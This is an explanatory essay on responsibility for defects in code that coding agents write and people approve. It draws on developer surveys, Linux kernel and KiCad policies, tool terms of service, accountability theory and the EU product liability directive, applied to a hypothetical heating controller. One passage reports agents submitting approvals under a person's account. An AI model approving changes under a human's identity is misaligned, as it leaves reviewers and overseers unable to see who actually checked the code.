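# Responsibility for defects in code written by people and AI together

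## How people and AI write code together, and what responsibility for a defect means

Much of the code in new software now comes from AI models that people direct. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result. Nobody has a comparable number for the whole industry. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, a looser measure than Google's.

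Some of that code contains defects, which are faults that can make a program fail or cause harm. Product liability law, which deals with harm from goods, calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When a person typed the faulty line, it was at least clear whose work it was, but when a model wrote it at one person's request and other people accepted it, it is much less clear who should have caught the fault, who should pay for the damage and who owes the victims an explanation.

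### From request to release

The tools in question are coding agents, AI models that plan and make changes to a codebase over many steps with limited supervision. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Copilot cloud agent from GitHub, the platform where many teams keep their code. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes a fairly typical process.

A person starts the process with a request, often a written description of a bug or a new feature. The agent combines the request with other relevant information into a prompt, and the model plans how to do the task. The agent then creates a branch, a separate copy of the code, and writes its changes there so they can't affect the product yet. It runs automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one. It also scans for security weaknesses and tries to fix what it finds.

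Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it joins the main codebase. A pull request puts the branch, a line-by-line comparison of old and new code (the "diff"), a discussion and a merge button in one place. It also records who proposed the change and who approved it, as *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out. Reviewers read the diff and comment, and the agent revises its code in response. An approver, the person whose recorded approval lets a change through, signs off. Somebody then merges the change into the main codebase, and the firm later releases the new version to its customers.

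People decide what to ask for and whether to accept what comes back, and the model makes most of the choices in between. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each part of the work. The table gives some of their answers as percentages, roughly in the order the work happens.

| Part of the work | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
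|---|---|---|---|
| Setting what a task must achieve | 83 | 9 | 8 |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 27 | 30 | 43 |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15 | 19 | 66 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| Final judgement that it is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 |

The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most respondents work in Germany, so the exact numbers aren't very informative. The pattern is still clear enough. The even split on review is striking because it means a model may write the code, write the tests and do a good share of the reviewing before a person makes the final decision.

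Data from real projects show a similar division, with agents often starting the work and people almost always merging it. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests, nearly all from the middle of 2025. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with three of the five tools studied (Cursor, Devin and Copilot). Across all five tools, automated accounts carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24%, and a person had already reviewed the change in 33 of those. A merge by a person doesn't mean that a person reviewed the change, however. About three quarters of the pull requests from OpenAI's tools reached an outcome with no recorded review.

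On GitHub, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who set Copilot to work doesn't count, so somebody else must approve before the merge (*Review output from Copilot*). The agent can't approve or merge its own pull request either, according to the GitHub documents collected in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026). But Copilot's reviewing function, which is separate from the agent that writes code, can now submit an approval that counts toward the required number, as GitHub announced in September in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can choose which files it covers. An approval under a person's name may also come from an agent using that person's account, as Manji found at a London start-up (*Who Approved This?*, 2026).

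### A heating controller that stays off in frost

A hypothetical firm sells a home heating controller with frost protection, which should keep the water in the pipes from freezing when the owners are away and the heating is off. The rule is to leave the boiler off while the house is at 5 °C or warmer, and to heat the house to 7 °C if it drops below 5 °C.

A developer asks a coding agent to rewrite this part of the program, and the agent reverses the comparison. The boiler now stays off at 5 °C and below. In any house warmer than 7 °C the new code behaves the same as the old, so nobody notices the mistake in ordinary use. The agent writes its own tests from the same misreading of the rule, and they pass. The firm requires one approval for a change. Two of the developer's colleagues approve this one without seeing the mistake. The firm merges the change and releases it in its next update.

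That winter, a family goes away during a cold spell and their pipes burst. They lose €40,000 worth of private property and the only copies of their personal photos. The water also ruins €20,000 worth of stock in the shop below.

### Four questions in one

Here, "Who is responsible?" can mean who produced the fault, who should have caught it, who pays for the damage, or who must repair the controller and explain what happened.

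Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, separates questions like these using a much smaller example, also invented. A model is adding a feature to a program that students use to enrol, and it writes the expression 1 / 0. A computer can't divide by zero, so the program will fail when it reaches that expression. The developer reads the diff without much attention and approves it. Later, the program reaches the expression, and a student cannot enrol.

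The model wrote the expression. The developer had set the task and accepted the output, but in Camargo's view, reviewing a line does not make the reviewer its producer. The developer should have caught the defect, and perhaps the people who designed the release process should have too. The student's claim to a working service is against the institution that runs enrolment, not against the developer or those who designed the release process. An engineer who had never seen the change may have to get enrolment running again. Camargo notes that saying "we co-created it" does not settle any of these points.

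Camargo also proposes a test for assigning responsibility, which requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied, and evidence connecting the two. The company that trained the heating firm's coding agent contributed to the inverted comparison, in the sense that a different model might have got it right. But that contribution doesn't establish what duty the company owed to a family it had never heard of.

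Developers also seem to distinguish between feeling that code is theirs and being accountable for it. In a study of 30 people by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, which Camargo cites, participants felt less ownership of the code when the AI contributed more of it, but their willingness to accept accountability for systems in real use stayed comparatively stable.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew a similar distinction in 1968, when he published a list of four senses of "responsibility". *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts from that list. In Hart's terms, producing the fault is causal responsibility, catching it is role-responsibility (the duties that come with a position), and paying for it is liability-responsibility. The fourth sense, capacity-responsibility, concerns whether someone can understand and control their own conduct,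 and it causes most of the difficulty with machines.

In the heating case, the agent produced the fault at the developer's request. It is less clear whether the developer, the two approvers, or whoever decided that tests written by the agent were good enough should have caught it. A warning in Camargo's note applies to that last decision: if every expected result comes from the generated code, the check depends on the code it is supposed to check.

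Who has to pay is a legal question. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and it comes in two main forms. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the family would have to show that somebody was careless, and a firm with two approvals on file would have a decent defense. Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defect, whether or not anyone was careless, so the two approvals would not matter. The family could therefore receive full compensation or none for the same burst pipe, depending on which rule a court applies.

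The repair is the simplest part, since only the firm can send a corrected update to its controllers. Explaining is harder, because a serious explanation needs someone obliged to give it and someone entitled to hear it.

### Accountability, and the responsibility gap

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about officials of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

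Scholars disagree about whether that last element belongs in the definition, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens keeps it because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates being held to account from just providing information. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Openness alone isn't enough. The heating firm is being transparent if it posts a technical note about the bug on its website, but it is accountable when it has to answer the questions of a judge who can order it to pay.

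A coding agent can produce an explanation of its change on request, but it can't be accountable in this sense because nothing that could happen to it would work as a consequence. A model has no legal standing or money, so nobody can sue it, and nobody can discipline it either. The company behind it can retrain or withdraw it, but the company makes that decision and bears its cost. Developers appear to accept this. Ververs and colleagues conclude from the writings of four prominent early users that an agent "can never be accountable for any task", and their survey respondents agreed overwhelmingly that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. These findings describe professional norms, and a court could still take a different view of who pays.

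Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some cases nobody can fairly be held responsible. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and are free to act otherwise. For ordinary machines, this means the operator is responsible for what the machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If you burn your house down with a candle in normal use, that is your fault, but if the candle explodes, you can blame the maker.

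This rule fails for machines that learn. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adjusting itself to traffic and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation, and the people running the building did not choose it. Nobody had enough control to be blamed fairly, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so law and moral practice would have to deal with the gap.

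Only part of this applies to the heating controller. Nobody can predict exactly what code an agent will write, but the finished code doesn't learn. It is one short comparison that gives the same wrong answer every time, and anyone at the firm could have read it before release. Matthias considers having a human expert verify a machine's output, but rejects this for his medical example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because it is meant for places that have no expert. A software firm does have experts. His argument is stronger where he points out that supervision can also be impossible for economic reasons, which could be the case at a firm whose agents write code faster than its staff can read it.

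Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Matthias describes only one of at least four responsibility gaps. His is a gap in culpability, where nobody can fairly be blamed. In the second, people may become unable to explain their own decisions to each other because an opaque system shaped them. In the third, citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public body. In the fourth, the people who build and use AI may not see preventing harm as their job. Gaps can also arise without a machine that learns, and large organisations have long produced them through what scholars call the problem of many hands.

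That older problem fits the heating case better than the lift does. The developer asked for a sensible change, and each approver could rely on the other and on the tests that had passed. The agent's maker had probably told users to check its output, as GitHub does. Each excuse is fairly reasonable, but together they leave the family with nobody to blame. Strict liability could still get the family paid, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating new liability rules as a complete solution, because such rules don't specify how the people involved should change what they do.

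### Five views

There are five competing views on cases like this one, but they partly address different questions. Some are mostly about catching defects, others about paying for them, and one is about explaining them.

- Whoever approves a change answers for it, whether a person or a model wrote the code.
- The supplier, meaning the business that puts the finished software on the market or into service, answers to the people it harms, whoever wrote the code.
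- The tool maker, meaning the company that provides the AI model or coding agent, should bear a share of the liability when its product writes the defect.
- What counts is a verified process: either the firm has documented evidence that the tool is reliable for the purpose (engineers call this tool qualification), or it checks the tool's output independently.
- After a failure, a review should work out what caused it before anyone looks for a culprit.

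## The view that whoever approves the code answers for it

Most programmers who write about coding agents think that whoever approves a change answers for it as if they had typed it themselves, and many treat this as too obvious to need an argument. They mean that the approver should have caught any defect and must explain why it got through. They say much less about who pays for it.

The argument for holding approvers responsible starts from what they know and can do. At a heating firm, for example, the approver knows that the code runs boilers and what frost protection is for, and sees the change before any customer does. The company that trained the model has none of this information. The approver can also reject the change, which is why approval is required, and the approver's name stays on the merge record.

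In firms where auditors inspect how software changes, each change must formally have one named person on it and a different named person on its approval, according to the essay *someone still has to sign it*. If agents submit changes through a shared account, the firm fails the check because no person is named on the change. It would also fail if a human had written the code and submitted it that way.

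### What the people who hold it say

In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that nobody can hold a computer accountable, so accountability is "your job as the human in the loop." He argues that because almost anyone can now prompt a model to produce a thousand-line patch, the valuable part is proof that the patch works, which the person submitting it should provide.

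The chair of the steering committee for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, makes a similar case in Adventures in Nodeland's *The Human in the Loop* (2026). "When I ship code, my name is on it," he writes. He gives most bugs and new features to AI first, then reviews every line. When the AI fixes a security hole, he checks that the fix closes it, even if the tests pass. He doesn't consider this new, because open-source maintainers have always had to judge code from strangers. He also admits that he has shipped contributions he did not fully understand, which later caused bugs that were harder to fix.

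Ververs and colleagues read the blogs of four early users of coding agents, who all hold themselves accountable for the code but don't all mean the same thing by it. Armin Ronacher reviews every line and treats each one as if he had written it. Mitchell Hashimoto backs out an agent's fix if he doesn't understand it, even when it works. Willison calls it a "dereliction of duty" to give colleagues a huge untested change and leave the checking to them. Peter Steinberger reads little of the code but keeps track of how the parts of the system fit together, which he says is usually enough.

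Steinberger's practice is awkward for this view, because an approver who doesn't read the code contributes little except a name. His practice may soon be less unusual. In May, Willison (2026) described what he called a disturbing realization that vibe coding, which means accepting AI code without attending to how it works, had started to converge with his own more careful use of agents.

In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 90% of agent users and 94% of non-users agreed that a developer who used an agent should be just as accountable for defective code as if they had written it. Most agent users (86%) also agreed that the cause of a defect can be an AI error, a human error or both, so they evidently don't think accountability has to depend on who or what caused the defect. But the accountability question was about the developer who used the agent. In a project with one maintainer, that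 person also approves the code, whereas at the heating firm one developer used the agent and two colleagues approved the result. The survey had no question about how to divide accountability in such a case.

Developers also expect to keep approving code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank. They reported spending a median of about three hours a week reviewing code, and 47% expected to spend more in five years, while 23% expected to spend less. Several thought human review would have to stay for legal reasons, one of them to avoid lawsuits against the company. The researchers are concerned that if AI tools write the code, flag the defects and propose the fixes, the human reviewer is still formally accountable, but it is less clear who judged the code.

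### Open-source projects that have written it down

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the plainest written versions of this rule. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document shipped with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Contributors add a Signed-off-by line to each patch (a proposed change) to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents must not add this line. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's license, add the line, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

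The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* add that submitters must understand their whole patch and be able to defend it. They should also disclose which tools they used, what they asked for and how they tested the result. Maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, may treat an AI-assisted patch like any other, demand extra testing or reject it outright.

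These rules put the main burden on the submitter and protect the approver's time, so they don't match the view exactly, but the approver still signs. A patch Brauner sent in July (2026, *coding-assistants*) carries his own sign-off, the names of three reviewers, and Jonathan Corbet's sign-off. It shortened the tag that discloses AI help, which until then had to name the model and its version, to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner thought that naming models gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Others wanted to drop the tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in a thread titled *Documentation* that he needed the signal to review such patches accordingly. He wrote that if people lied about using AI, "that's on them".

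It is less clear what consequences "full responsibility" carries. The certificate covers the right to submit code, which is a copyright question, and doesn't promise that the code works. Even on copyright, the developers were unsure who would be liable. Steven Rostedt supposed that liability lay with whoever used AI to submit a patch, and Ryabitsev (2025), in *Documentation*, asked what would happen if the lawyers disagreed. The kernel's license also disclaims any warranty, so a company whose servers crash has little chance of successfully suing the person who signed. In practice, a kernel developer is responsible to other kernel developers, who can demand an explanation and a fix, and can stop accepting that person's patches.

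Other projects have different rules. KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, accepts AI-written code if the contributor discloses it. But KiCad's *Tool-Generated Content Policy* requires people to write the commit messages, descriptions and comments themselves, except when they use machine translation. The main reason is that describing a change in your own words helps ensure that you understand it and can be accountable for it. Writing the description takes little effort and tests understanding better than a signature does.

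QEMU, which emulates one kind of computer on another, "essentially bans" AI-generated contributions, according to the Linux news site LWN. QEMU objected that contributors could not honestly certify the origin of code that a model had produced. A project that takes this position rejects the idea that a person can make AI code their own by reading and signing it. LWN also reported the opposite argument from the kernel developer Mark Brown, who expected people to use the tools whatever the rules were and so wanted to encourage openness. His colleague David Hildenbrand worried that contributors who couldn't explain their patches would pass his questions back to the tool.

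### What the tool contracts say about it

The companies that sell coding tools have written a related division of responsibility into their terms of service. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by topic, such as ownership or liability, and then settled their disagreements. In general, users own what the tool produces and are responsible for its correctness. OpenAI's terms, for instance, give users ownership of the output and require them to evaluate it for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate".

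The providers differ more in how they handle claims and losses. Several ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses and legal costs.

| Provider | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|
| GitHub (Copilot) | The user must make sure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
| Replit | The user covers any loss Replit suffers from that user's use of the platform |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | The user covers claims over unauthorized use, breaches of law, and content the user submitted |
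| JetBrains | The user covers claims about their own inputs and outputs |
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | Anthropic's total liability stops at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI (enterprise services) | OpenAI covers some claims about output, but not if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features |

OpenAI's promise is the only one in the table that favors the customer, and it is aimed at claims such as copyright infringement, so it would not cover a burst pipe. If a lone inventor had built the heating controller with an Anthropic consumer subscription that had cost $240 so far, the inventor could recover at most $240 under the cap in Anthropic's consumer terms, though the damage came to €60,000.

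Treude doubts that developers absorb much of the terms for AI coding tools, because the important clauses are in long legal texts that most people see once, when they open an account. Under those terms, an agent's actions also count as the user's own. Treude thinks this was reasonable when the tools only suggested code to a person who was already writing, but is less so now that an agent can carry out many steps with little supervision. He proposes recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who merged the result.

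These contracts bind only the provider and its customer, which in the heating example is the firm. The two colleagues who clicked "approve" have promised the provider nothing as individuals, and the family whose pipes burst never agreed to any terms. The contracts show that the tool makers don't intend to answer for defects, but they aren't an endorsement of the approver view.

### What an approver can lose

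A surgeon or a lawyer who is careless enough can lose the license to practice, but most programmers have no such license. The council that sets engineering licensing exams in the United States introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. Some jurisdictions restrict who may use the title "engineer", but in most places anyone may write and approve software for a living.

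Under the Software Engineering Code of Ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society adopted jointly in 1999, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specification and passes appropriate tests. Managers should also not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project, which matters to people who need to refuse an approval. But a professional society can do little more than expel a member, and a programmer can have a full career without joining one.

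That leaves the employer and the courts. An employer can ask an approver what happened, take away their right to approve changes, or dismiss them. For most approvers, the employer is the only forum, in Bovens' sense, they will ever face.

The family could also sue an approver personally for negligence, arguing that a reasonably careful reviewer would have seen the mistake. They would have little reason to, since in most legal systems an employer is liable for harm its employees carelessly cause on the job, and the employer has more money. German courts also limit what the firm can recover from its employee, usually to nothing if the lapse was slight. In the United States, courts have mostly declined to hold programmers to the kind of professional standard that applies to doctors. A federal court in New Jersey rejected "computer malpractice" as early as 1979, in *Chatlos Systems v. National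 Cash Register*. Freelancers are more exposed, because they have no employer for the customer to sue instead.

The blog post *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, from March 2026, makes a much gloomier forecast. It predicts that AI companies will say they never meant anyone to use their models unsupervised, managers will say that technical matters were the technical staff's job, and the lowest-ranking person within reach will become the scapegoat. Its example is James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison for his part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. His case is a poor precedent for a missed defect, because he knew what the software was for and pleaded guilty to taking part in a conspiracy. The heating firm's approvers made an honest mistake, and prosecutors rarely pursue those.

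### A lawyer who signed what an AI had drafted

The legal profession, which does have licenses, has readily applied something close to the approver view. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer appealing a defendant's prison sentence had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI legal research tool, which drafted the briefs. The judges became suspicious partly because one brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

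The authorities in the briefs were real, but three of the quotations did not appear in them. The briefs also misreported two earlier decisions. In one, the court had upheld the kind of sentence increase that the defendant was challenging, but the brief claimed it had reversed the increase. The lawyer had worked on the first draft for six hours, had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career, and accepted full responsibility. The appeals court still denied him any pay for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It added that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong even if a trusted company supplies it.

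Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) point out in *When the Tool Breaks* that Thomson Reuters, which makes CoCounsel, "was not named in any proceeding". They want courts to apply strict liability to companies that sell such tools for legal research. The lawyer's failure to check would then count as comparative fault, which reduces what the company owes without canceling it. Their complaint that the lawyer and the company were treated differently is fair, but the case concerned only a lawyer's duties to the court. Nobody had brought a claim against Thomson Reuters, so the judges had no occasion to decide whether the company was at fault.

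Like someone who approves code written with AI, the lawyer put his name to a machine's draft and could have refused to. But his draft was easier to check, because he could look up a quotation in the case, whereas a reviewer often has to work out what the code should do before judging whether it does it. The lawyer also answered to a court that could question and punish him within weeks, and programmers have no equivalent body. Even in this strict system, holding him accountable didn't compensate the defendant for the harm, who got a new lawyer and a longer wait.

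### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection to this view the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 article that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology and the organization behind it, by absorbing the blame for a failure over which that person had little control.

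One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a control room light led the operators to think the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so.

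A developer's essay, *Scapegoat in the loop* (2026), begins, like Willison's argument, from the fact that a computer can't be accountable, then continues, "Therefore we must find a human to blame." The two writers agree on the premise and on who ends up answering, but disagree about whether that person has any real control over what happens or is only there to take the blame.

The obvious reply is that approvers can refuse, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 had to fly the aircraft when the autopilot handed it over. A pull request can wait, and a reviewer who can't follow a change can send it back. This reply is strongest in open source, where maintainers have no boss and the kernel's guidelines let them reject a patch without detailed review if the submitter can't defend it. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) gives the example of Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests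 from people who aren't yet trusted. He also mentions OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting when he wrote.

An employee's right to refuse is weaker. A reviewer who sends back most of what the agents produce will hold up everyone else's work, and may soon have to explain the delay to a manager who bought the agents to speed things up. The right is also useless against a mistake the reviewer doesn't notice, and AI code that looks right is easy to approve without checking it closely. The moral argument depends on whether the approver had enough time and information to judge the change, and could have rejected it without being punished. I expect most people would find the blame fair under those conditions, but an approver whose employer has removed them is much closer to Elish's operators.

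There is also some evidence of how responsible people feel for code they accept without writing much of it. In the experiment that Camargo cites, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026), in *Whose Code Is It?*, had developers program with an AI assistant at three levels of autonomy: it gave minimal help, made substantial suggestions, or wrote the complete code. Participants felt less responsible at the middle and high levels than at the low one, though they still felt some responsibility. When asked whose work it was and who was responsible, they mostly named the human at the lowest level and the AI at the highest, but their willingness to accept accountability stayed steady across all three.

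This result partly supports the approver view, since people apparently accept the rule even for code that doesn't feel like theirs. But someone who feels less responsible may well check less carefully, and the participants faced no consequences for agreeing to be accountable in an experiment. They had also helped make the code, so an approver who opens a colleague's pull request after the agent has finished has even less reason to feel that the code is theirs.

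### The two approvals at the heating firm

Under this view, the two colleagues who approved the heating change must answer for it, and so must the developer if the firm follows the kernel's rule or the opinion of the survey respondents. Elish's objection doesn't entirely excuse the approvers. The frost rule takes one sentence to state, the mistake was in a single comparison, and either of them could have found it by asking what the boiler does when the house is at 3 °C. But they saw passing tests that the agent had written from its own misreading. Those tests misled them much as the light misled the operators at Three Mile Island, because a pass only meant that the code did what the agent had intended.

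The firm can ask each approver what they checked. It may learn that one looked only at the tests and the other relied on the first, and it can then require someone to test the program below 5 °C before the next release. The approver view works well for this part of the problem because the people it holds responsible can explain what they checked.

It does very little for the family or the shopkeeper, who don't know who approved the change and have no contract with those people.

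The case against the approvers would also be weaker if the firm had asked each of them to review 40 agent-written changes that day. They would have had the same formal right to refuse, but someone above them would have made the decision that mattered by setting the pace. Ronacher compares this with the textile industry, where individual weavers stopped being responsible for bad cloth once weaving moved into factories, and the factory answered for it and replaced it. He thinks software may go the same way, although he doesn't yet see how.

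## The view that the supplier answers, whoever wrote the code

On this view, the heating firm owes the family with the burst pipes for the damage, because their house froze when the controller it sold them failed. The family doesn't need to know how the firm writes its software. The firm can settle internally whether a developer, a coding agent or an outside contractor wrote the faulty comparison, and which approver should have spotted it.

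The main argument is that the family can't see whether an agent wrote the update, how many people looked at it or which tests ran, and the firm holds all the records that could show this. The firm also made the choices that mattered. It picked the coding agent, decided that one approval was enough, relied on tests that the agent had written for its own code, and chose the release date. If the approvers had too many changes to read that day, the firm set that pace too, so making the firm pay avoids much of Elish's objection about blaming the nearest person.

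Another argument is that the supplier can best absorb the loss. In 1944 Gladys Escola, a waitress, won a negligence case in the Supreme Court of California after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. One of the judges, Roger Traynor, wrote separately that the bottler should have been liable even if it had been careful. He argued that a manufacturer can insure against such accidents and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas one injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it. If the heating firm sells 100,000 controllers a year, for example, it can cover one €40,000 claim a year by adding 40 cents to the price of each.

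A firm that did everything right may still find it unfair to be held liable. The usual reply is that compensation isn't a punishment, and that whoever profits from a product should also bear the cost when it fails. This argument is stronger for a large manufacturer than for one person selling an app, who may have no insurance and too few customers to spread the cost across.

### The heating controller under the EU directive

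The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) turns this view into law for defective products, and replaces a 1985 directive that Traynor's reasoning had influenced. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, contain much the same argument about information, that victims are often at a significant disadvantage in finding out how a manufacturer made a product and how it works.

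Suppose the family lives in Germany, buys its controller in January 2027 and receives the faulty update that autumn, and the pipes burst in December. Under Article 4, "product" includes software, whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. The controller is a physical object, so it would have counted as a product anyway, and the change matters more for programs sold on their own. The result would be the same if the faulty comparison ran on the firm's server, which then sent commands to the controller over the internet. Article 4 calls this a related service, meaning a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions, and counts it as a component of the product.

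It is harder to tell a product from a service when there is no device and the customer just gets a result. A firm that sells software for calculating pipe insulation is selling a product, but an engineer who uses the same software to advise a customer is providing a service, which the directive doesn't cover. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests looking at who chooses the software, decides when it runs, provides its input and checks its output. If the customer does most of this, the software is a product. The institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, offers this test tentatively until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the matter.

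### What the family can claim, and why the shop can't

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, the destruction or corruption of data, and damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to turn these rules into national law, explains why the defective product is excluded. Product liability protects people's interest in keeping the rest of their property intact, while warranty law covers whether they got what they paid for.

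| Loss | Under the directive |
|---|---|
| The family's €40,000 of private property | Covered in full |
| A laptop used for both work and leisure | Covered |
| Work files on that laptop | Not covered |
| Digital photos on a drive that the water ruined | Covers the cost of recovering them; payment for sentimental value depends on national law |
| The controller itself | Not covered; a warranty claim against the seller |
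| The shop's €20,000 of stock | Not covered |

The old German rules deducted €500 from each claim for property damage, but the new directive has no such deduction. The family will probably get less for the photos than they hope. With a backup, they would have had no material loss. Without one, they can claim what a recovery service charges, but compensation for non-material loss is available under German law mainly when someone has suffered a personal injury. If the family's home insurer has already paid for the damage, it can take over the claim under Article 5 and pursue the firm.

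The same water ruined the shop's stock, but the shopkeeper cannot claim for it under the directive because the stock is property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a company owns the shop, Article 5 also rules out a claim, because it gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings. A private bicycle that the shopkeeper kept in the back room would be covered.

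This boundary doesn't follow easily from the argument for the view. The shopkeeper can't see inside the heating firm any better than the family can, and had even less to do with the firm because he never bought the controller. Insurance doesn't explain the difference either, since a family can insure its furniture just as a shop can insure its stock. The recitals base the boundary on the directive's purpose of protecting natural persons, and they exclude professional data partly to prevent too many lawsuits.

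### Whether the controller was defective, and who is liable

Article 7 applies the usual test of the safety people are entitled to expect, and also counts a product as defective if it lacks safety that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large can expect, so it doesn't matter whether this family was unusually trusting. It considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the manufacturer's instructions. When the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and frost protection is much the same.

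The firm can't avoid liability by telling owners in the manual to check their pipes in cold weather, because a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. But if the firm sends out a corrected update after the accident, that update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, and Article 4 defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as the maker by putting their name on it. The heating firm fits this definition, regardless of who or what wrote the code. The maker of a defective component is also liable. It is less clear whether that could include the company behind the coding agent, since the agent isn't part of the finished controller. If the heating firm were based outside the EU, the family could also claim against the importer.

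Since this is strict liability, the two approvals have no bearing on any of it.

### How the family proves its case

The family still has to prove that the controller was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They can start with a plumber's report, weather records and the fact that the boiler never came on. If this evidence makes the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court protects the firm's trade secrets during disclosure.

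The heating firm might have to disclose the pull request, the agent's tests and any temperature readings the controller sent back. It might also have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can ask for them in an easily understood form. The law firm Freshfields describes the possible disclosure of source code as a major concern for software and AI developers. Countries are applying the rule differently. According to Inside Privacy, a blog run by the law firm Covington, Denmark's draft lets courts order newly compiled documents, whereas Finland's covers only how a party presents evidence it already has.

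Article 10 then allows the court to presume certain things unless the firm disproves them.

- If the firm doesn't disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The same applies if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. These can include cybersecurity rules such as those in the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The same applies again if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary conditions. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle, which is more or less what happened to Escola.
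- Once it is clear that the product was defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a typical kind. Burst pipes are typical of failed frost protection.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The EU wrote the last of these partly with AI in mind, and a claimant can use it without explaining how an AI system works. The family in the heating example probably won't need it, because an expert can set the temperature sensor to 3 °C and watch the boiler stay off. It would be hard to explain why the model wrote the comparison backwards, but that happened before release, and the court doesn't have to examine it.

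### The firm's defenses

Article 11 contains the defenses, and the firm has to prove any that it relies on. The most tempting is that the defect didn't exist when the product went on sale, since the family bought a working controller in January and the fault appeared in the autumn. That would often be enough for a bottle or a ladder, but the defense isn't available when the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control. Article 4 defines control to include the ability to send updates, so the firm remains responsible for a connected controller after the sale. The defense is also unavailable if the firm fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Freshfields thinks this might effectively oblige manufacturers to keep their products up to date, although the recitals state that the directive creates no such duty.

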